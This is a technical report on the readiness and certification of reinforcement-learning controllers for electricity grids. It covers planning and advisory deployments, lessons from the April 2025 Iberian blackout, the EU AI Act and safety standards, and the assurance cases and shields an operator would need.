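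Planning gives engineers time to check a proposal before anyone acts on it. *Multi-Stage Transmission Line Flow Control Using Centralized and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes policies for planning the grid of China's Zhejiang province. One policy adjusts generators to relieve overloaded lines, and if that isn't enough, others move demand between local substations. The researchers tested them on real planning cases, including line failures, but not on the live grid. In Europe, *HUGO* (2024), a study of topology control, cites GridOptions, a tool that helps manage overloads through switching. GridOptions is also a planning aid, since its developers describe it as a real-world tool for day-ahead use.

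Advisory systems propose actions during operation. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans, 2020) presents RL as a way to suggest switching actions to control-room staff. One co-author worked at the Dutch and German grid operator TenneT. The policy ran a simulated 14-bus grid successfully for 965 of 1,000 test weeks. If it acted alone, failing in 3.5 percent of weeks would mean nearly two blackouts a year. It could still be useful as advice, because an operator can reject a bad suggestion if there is time to recognise it.

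The best-known candidate for closed-loop control is Grid Mind, a voltage controller from a research institute of State Grid, China's largest grid company. Some accounts mention a trial in Jiangsu province, but Su and colleagues do not include one among their deployments. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports a test on a simulated 14-bus grid. Even a control-room trial wouldn't establish closed-loop control, because software can read live measurements there without its commands reaching any equipment.

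The simulated test was also easier than it looked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) found that the policy had learned just two sets of generator voltages, which between them solved every scenario. An engineer could have specified these by hand instead of using a neural network. Voltage never fell too low, even at the highest demand tested, so the policy only had to correct high voltages.

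According to public evidence as of 2026, learned grid controllers are used for planning and advice, while conventional automatic devices still handle closed-loop control. Su and colleagues recommend keeping conventional methods for the most critical tasks for now. They consider safe RL unsuitable for protection relays, which must respond to every kind of fault within milliseconds, and for core dispatch, where optimisers offer firmer assurance that the grid will stay within its limits.

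### Whether a worst-case policy has controlled critical infrastructure

The table compares the trials for which researchers have published the most detail.

| Trial | What the policy controlled | Fallback | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling at two sites (published 2022) | Settings for the cooling plant | Usual rules take over if no action is safe | The site's own data, with cautious predictions |
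| TCV (2022) | All 19 control coils | Conventional controller, before the handover only | Randomised |
| TCV shutdowns (2025) | A path planned in advance | Planners can revise the path before the discharge | Varied simulations |
| DIII-D (2025) | 18 shaping coils | Separate fast stabiliser, which operators can leave on | Randomised |
| EXL-50U (2026) | One coil, for the plasma's height | Usual controller outside a set window | One past discharge |

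None of these policies was trained against an adversary or a worst-case model, and none controlled critical infrastructure in the usual sense. The coal plants and gas turbines come closer, but Su and colleagues do not report worst-case training for either. So no public deployment described here shows a policy trained for the worst case directly controlling critical infrastructure.

This answer is limited because companies don't publish everything they run, and accounts of some commercial systems include little detail about how the policy was trained. It also depends on what counts as critical infrastructure, which could include a hospital's cooling plant. Nobody seems to have tried worst-case training on real equipment, so the lack of deployments doesn't show that it has failed there. Su and colleagues consider robust RL suitable in principle for uncertain grids but rate its real-world applicability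 as limited, partly because it is complex to train.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Any worst case chosen for training is a guess about what a real one would contain. Researchers can check such guesses against the blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, presented the official account, the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), on 20 March 2026. The 49-member panel found no single cause.

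The problem was high voltage. Long transmission lines raise voltage when they carry little power, and other equipment has to hold it down by absorbing reactive power. Generators do part of this, as do shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the grid when voltage is high.

Voltage began to vary noticeably at about 10:30. Later in the morning, power began to oscillate across the grid, and the Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure to damp the oscillations. This worked, but it also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Operators had disconnected some reactors because voltage dipped during the oscillations. They switched the reactors by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of reactor capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

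| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose further and protection systems disconnected more generators. Many of these systems had settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, while Portugal allowed 420. Spain's higher limit left little room between the legal maximum and the voltage at which generators disconnect.

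Many wind and solar plants could not help, because they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. For example, a solar plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power when producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 units at 50 megawatts, no matter how high the voltage is. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required.

The three large losses totaled 2,010 megawatts, about 8 percent of the Spanish demand of 25,638 megawatts reported by the trade publication Digital Substation. Within seconds, the blackout cut off all of that demand and all of Portugal's. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, this was the first blackout in continental Europe's shared grid to involve both cascading generator disconnections and rising voltage.

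### Analysis: the blackout beside the simulator trials

The comparison below is analysis and isn't part of the Expert Panel's findings.

| | Spain, 28 April 2025 | Simulator trials |
|---|---|---|
| What disconnected | Generators, through their own protection | Mostly lines, through an opponent |
| How failures spread | High voltage | Overloaded lines |
| Duration | 24 seconds from the first large loss to separation | Five minutes per step in Grid2Op, an hour in Chung and Zhang's voltage trial |
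| Protection settings | Often different from the requirements | As programmed |
| Effect of the operators' remedies | Damped the oscillations but raised the voltage | Whatever the simulator includes |

Topology controllers are usually rewarded for spare capacity on the lines. In Spain, that capacity increased as the danger grew, so a controller trained on this alone would have received rising rewards shortly before the grid collapsed. The contest simulator also manages voltage automatically, so no choice of opponent could have produced this blackout.

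Trials that disconnect generators come closer to the Spanish blackout, but they can still miss how it happened. In the detailed example from Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues, an attack on power stations lowered the voltage, whereas losing generators in Spain raised it. Chung and Zhang's trial includes high voltages, but it treats a voltage above the limit as a violation and continues the simulation, while in Spain the high voltage disconnected the next power station.

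Allowing more failures would not fix this. An N-k set would need a very large k to cover the Spanish cascade, and training would then include thousands of unrelated combinations. If the simulator modeled overvoltage protection, a single early loss could set off the whole sequence. The designer could add uncertainty about the voltage at which each generator disconnects, which would also cover incorrect settings. These changes are easier to identify in hindsight, since an uncertainty set built only from earlier European blackouts would have omitted cascading overvoltage, which had never happened there.

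Timing limits what a learned controller could have done. One that acts every five minutes has only an 8 percent chance of acting in a given 24-second period. It would have had about 24 decisions between 10:30 and 12:30, so its best chance was to prepare during those two hours, but the right action kept changing. The reactors that Spain needed at 12:32 would have worsened the earlier voltage dips, so a policy trained only against high voltage might have caused a different failure.

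The blackout also raises doubts about cutting demand, a common last resort. Automatic systems in Spain and Portugal disconnected customers to save the grid, but this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Cutting demand reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage. A shield that falls back on cutting demand would need to check the voltage first and have another option, such as connecting reactors automatically.

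A simulator trial based on this event should compare the learned policy with a conventional controller. Spain's wind and solar plants mostly kept reactive power at a fixed ratio to active power, so the obvious comparison is a simple rule that makes each plant absorb more reactive power as its local voltage rises. ENTSO-E (2026) recommends better voltage control by generators, among other solutions it describes as "already technologically deployable". Unless a learned policy outperformed the simple rule in a simulated version of the blackout, the event would be a reason to change the settings on existing equipment rather than install a learned controller.

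## Standards, law and the case an operator would have to make

An operator who wanted a learned policy to switch lines on a live grid would have to convince a regulator or another assessor that it was safe enough to use. The assessor's decision to allow a system into use is called certification. The assessor would ask what conditions the policy has to handle, what evidence shows that it can, what happens when it fails and who is responsible. Existing rules answer parts of these questions, but none deals specifically with RL controllers.

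### When grid control is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding in every member state and places heavy duties on high-risk systems. In infrastructure, these are systems used as safety components in running digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined "safety component". A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves performance or efficiency doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

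A developer could try to avoid the high-risk classification by describing a topology controller as a way to save on redispatch, since the regulation's preamble lets the developer define the intended purpose. That argument is weak for a controller that operates breakers by itself, because a bad switching action could black out a hospital. E & M powernews' *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) also counts AI for switching operations and grid stability as high-risk.

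The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published before the July amendments, are narrower. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), they cover only systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and only at companies designated as critical entities. So the same controller could be high-risk at a national transmission operator but not at a small distributor. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

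It is less clear whether a controller that only advises operators is high-risk. In the draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, software that looks for anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it only flags anomalies for a human operator to check. The page also excludes software that warns of outages, because a false warning doesn't cause an outage. A bad switching suggestion could cause one if the operator followed it, and Tjhay and colleagues treat congestion management as high-risk even when a dispatcher accepts or rejects every suggestion. None of the electricity examples covers a controller that switches lines. The closest comparison is in road traffic, where software that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk but software that only analyses traffic flow is not.

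The duties for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private operator could therefore install a controller in November 2027 and stay exempt by never changing its design, which gives it a reason to keep an old policy in place while the grid changes.

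Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. It mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and it requires measures against inputs designed to make a model err. But it doesn't specify how large a false reading a policy must withstand, which outages it must survive or how often it may fail. A developer who trained only on random line cuts and one who trained against a learned adversary could both claim to comply. Technical standards are meant to supply the detail, and the Parliament and Council cited the standards' late arrival as one reason for amending the Act.

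The EU AI Act's data rules don't fit RL well. They require good training, validation and test data, but a policy that learns in Grid2Op produces much of its own data by acting. An assessor would have to examine the simulator and the opponent used in training as well as the recorded demand and weather. The assessor may also be the developer, because under the Act as adopted in 2024, companies that supply high-risk AI for critical infrastructure check their own compliance without an outside body.

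### Technical standards

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is a voluntary standard for assessing the robustness of neural networks with formal methods, such as the proofs described earlier. It defines two properties useful for grid control, among others. Stability means that small changes in the input don't change the output, and reachability concerns whether the system can end up in certain states, such as a blackout. Tjhay and colleagues point out that the standard mainly suits tasks like classification and has no metrics for these properties. They adapt it to RL with two of their own measures, using changed decisions to test stability and survival time to test reachability. An assessor would still have to decide what score is good enough.

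Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment doing its job, such as a relay disconnecting an overheated line. The basic standard, IEC 61508, is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It sets four levels based on how often a safety function may fail. For a function that works continuously, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, and the highest requires fewer than one in 100 million hours. Demonstrating even the lowest level from operation alone would take about 34 years without a failure.

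Engineers rely partly on a strict development process, in which they trace each part of the software to a written requirement. Nobody can do this for the individual weights of a neural network. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 doesn't address RL. It does mention AI as a way to correct faults, but recommends against that use at every safety integrity level above the lowest.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a non-binding report from 2024, is more permissive. It covers AI in general rather than RL, and it classifies uses by how the AI relates to the safety function. A policy that decided when to disconnect an overheated line would be part of that function. A topology controller working alongside independent relays would be outside it, but could still affect it by overloading lines and making the relays act more often. The topology controller would be much easier to justify. A follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440,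 is meant to turn this approach into requirements.

### North American rules and official guidance

NERC's reliability standards become binding in the United States once the federal energy regulator, FERC, approves them. They specify what operators must achieve, such as a real-time assessment every 30 minutes, but contain no test for a learned policy. They also require people in real-time control positions to hold a NERC certificate, but there is no equivalent examination for software. In March, FERC (2026) approved 11 revised cybersecurity standards that let utilities run systems on virtual machines. Such rules protect the computers that might host a policy but do not assess the quality of its decisions.

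In its statements on AI, NERC encourages more than it demands. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy, focuses on how AI could support reliability. NERC can also issue voluntary guidelines, as it did in May 2026 for large new electricity users. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) explains that this guideline creates no binding standard but suggests wider regulation may follow. NERC could take the same approach to learned controllers.

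On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The order is binding and covers all AI, including RL. It also requires utilities to disclose their procedures for managing AI, but it doesn't set a performance standard.

The most relevant official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in total. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and mentions RL only once, in a list of machine-learning techniques, but much of its advice would apply to a grid policy. It recommends limiting AI's active control of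 equipment without a human in the loop, and setting thresholds for returning control to a system without AI. It also warns that AI may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires, and that current AI standards mostly suit office computing.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

When the rules don't set a pass mark, safety engineers often write an assurance case, which consists of a claim about the system, evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. Suppose an operator claims that no single line loss will overload another line on the real grid, and offers an exhaustive N-1 test in a simulator as evidence. The operator then has to show that the simulator's line loadings match the real ones and that the tested month resembles the months ahead. Each of these is a further claim that needs evidence, and the assurance case has to state it explicitly, whereas a test report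 can leave it out.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to RL. Its SAFE-RL framework has three goals: readiness for real conditions, risk management and human control. These are divided into ten subgoals and 17 questions. The framework uses questions because a developer who sets out to support a claim may notice only the evidence in its favour.

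Three RL specialists tried the framework, two on small drones and one on small ground vehicles. One question was whether the system can detect an attack or conditions outside its training. The first specialist proposed measuring how far new observations lie from the training data. The second admitted to having no complete answer, but the published table still marks the reply with a tick as well as a question mark. Two of the three specialists were also co-authors of the paper, which describes no independent check of the answers. The trial therefore shows that developers can work with the questions, but not that doing so makes a system safer. A grid version would also need its own questions, such as which line losses the training included.

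### A sketch for a topology controller

This illustrative case doesn't come from an operator. A policy switches lines and busbars every five minutes, and a shield runs an N-1 check on each proposed action. Control-room staff can take over, and protection relays work independently. The top claim is that, within stated conditions, adding the policy doesn't increase the expected harm to customers from power cuts.

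| Sub-claim | Evidence available | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The stated conditions cover what the grid will face | The operator's contingency list, weather records, past blackouts | Failures that nobody has listed, such as wrong protection settings |
| The policy keeps lines within limits after each listed loss | Exhaustive N-1 tests, and tailored adversaries for multiple losses | Controllers still fail in many simulated weeks on large grids |
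| False measurements don't cause harmful switching | Proofs for single decisions, tests with perturbation agents | Proofs cover only small errors, and a learned attacker caused frequent blackouts |
| The shield stops unsafe actions and has a safe alternative | Code review, simulation of blocked actions | Sometimes no safe action exists |
| The simulator matches the grid | Comparison of predicted and measured flows | No data on states that only the new policy would reach |
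| Staff can take over in time | Control-room drills | Cascades that last seconds |
| Someone reassesses the policy when conditions change | Logs, and alarms for unfamiliar states | No agreed threshold for reassessment |

The second row is the weakest for a policy that would act alone. Even the strongest contest controller described earlier, which used no learned policy, failed in about one in nine practice weeks when it couldn't use its loophole. The contest grid lost lines far more often than most real grids do, so this failure rate doesn't carry over to them, but it doesn't prove the sub-claim either.

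Running the policy in parallel with human operators, without letting it act, would improve the evidence for several rows. Engineers could compare its proposals with the operators' decisions and check the simulator against the real flows. The CISA guidance similarly recommends testing on dedicated equipment first, then on realistic systems outside live operation, and only then in production. But a parallel run can't show what happens after the policy's own actions, because the operators' actions determine the next state. The operator would eventually have to let the policy control a few substations where staff and relays could contain a mistake.

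### Questions the rules leave open

Someone has to choose the uncertainty set. The developer knows the policy best but benefits from a small set, because the policy is more likely to pass. Grid operators know their equipment and already keep contingency lists, but those lists leave out false measurements. A regulator could set a minimum for everyone. Publishing the whole test would be a mistake, because designers adapt well to known rules, as they did with the contest controller that kept lines open to avoid attacks. A published minimum combined with some undisclosed tests would be harder to exploit.

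The acceptable failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose a region has ten local outages a year that each affect 10,000 people, and a blackout every 50 years that affects 10 million. On average, 300,000 people a year lose power. A policy that halved the local outages but doubled the blackouts would cut the number of events almost in half but raise that average to 450,000. An assessor who looked only at the number of failures would approve it. The top claim in the sketch therefore refers to expected harm, although the blackout rate is by far the hardest part of that to estimate.

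If every retrained version needed full approval, a policy like the one in Google and DeepMind's cooling trials, which was retrained every day, could never operate. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the developer planned and documented them at the first assessment. A developer could therefore submit the retraining procedure in advance, along with the tests that each new version must pass. But this rule covers only changes to the AI system. A new power line or a large solar park can make the old evidence obsolete even if the policy stays the same, so an approval should also list the grid changes that would end it.

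A safety case can easily give a shield too much credit. Suppose the policy proposes an unsafe action once in 1,000 decisions and the shield misses one unsafe action in 1,000. With a decision every five minutes, the policy makes about 105 unsafe proposals a year. If the two fail independently, an unsafe action gets through about once in ten years. But if a tenth of the unsafe proposals come from false measurements that also make the shield fail, more than ten get through every year. Functional-safety engineers already allow for such common-cause failures, and an assessor could require separate sensors for the shield before giving it full credit.

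The case should count human operators as a safeguard only against failures that leave them time to act. A line that overheats over 20 minutes may leave enough time, but Spain's 24-second cascade did not. CISA and its partners warn that AI that directly influences control can let problems escalate before operators notice, and that reliance on AI can erode the skills needed for manual operation. An operator who has approved hundreds of good suggestions may stop checking them carefully. Drills that include deliberately bad suggestions would show how many of them staff catch.

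Liability is also unsettled. In North America, the registered operator has to meet NERC's standards whatever software it uses. The AI Act divides duties between a system's supplier and its user. If a grid operator substantially modifies a policy it bought, perhaps by retraining it, the supplier's legal duties can pass to the operator. The amended Act then requires the original supplier to share documentation and known failure modes, unless the supplier had ruled out such changes. The Act also requires written agreements with companies that supply tools for a high-risk system, but exempts free and open-source tools. A developer who trained a policy in the open-source simulator Grid2Op therefore could not count on such an agreement with RTE and would be solely responsible for vouching for the simulator.

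Those duties don't decide who pays for a blackout. New EU product-liability rules treat software as a product if it goes on sale after 9 December 2026, so people injured by a defective policy could claim against its developer. They would still have to show that the policy was defective, which may be difficult if an operator had approved the action, the shield had passed it and a relay had the wrong setting.

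### Certifying the safeguards or the policy

One response to these difficulties is to treat the policy as untrusted and certify only what surrounds it, such as the shield, the relays and the fallback controller. The Simplex and Safe-visor designs do this, and the CISA guidance is broadly consistent with this approach because it emphasizes fallback systems and human control. The advantage, as with built-in guarantees, is that the assessment stays valid when the policy is retrained. The approach is convincing where a simple fallback is always available. For example, a cooling plant can return to its usual rules, and an inverter to a fixed response curve.

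Topology control is harder because doing nothing isn't always safe, and a shield that could always find a safe sequence of switches would already solve the control problem. A bad policy can also trigger its safeguards constantly, which increases the chance that one eventually fails.

Others would therefore assess the policy itself. Tjhay and colleagues designed their measures for conformity assessment of trained agents under the AI Act, and most of the SAFE-RL questions about training also concern the policy. Such tests find weaknesses that a shield might hide until it fails, but their results stop being valid when the policy or the grid changes. Article 15 doesn't settle the dispute, since it applies to the AI system and accepts backups as a source of robustness.

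For topology control, it is probably better to certify the safeguards strictly and limit how often the policy may depend on them. In the shield example, the policy made about 105 unsafe proposals a year. An assessor could check a rate like that in a few months of parallel operation, whereas confirming that an unsafe action gets through less than once in ten years would take about 30 years. The assessor would also have to test for common-cause failures by feeding the same false measurements to the policy and the shield.
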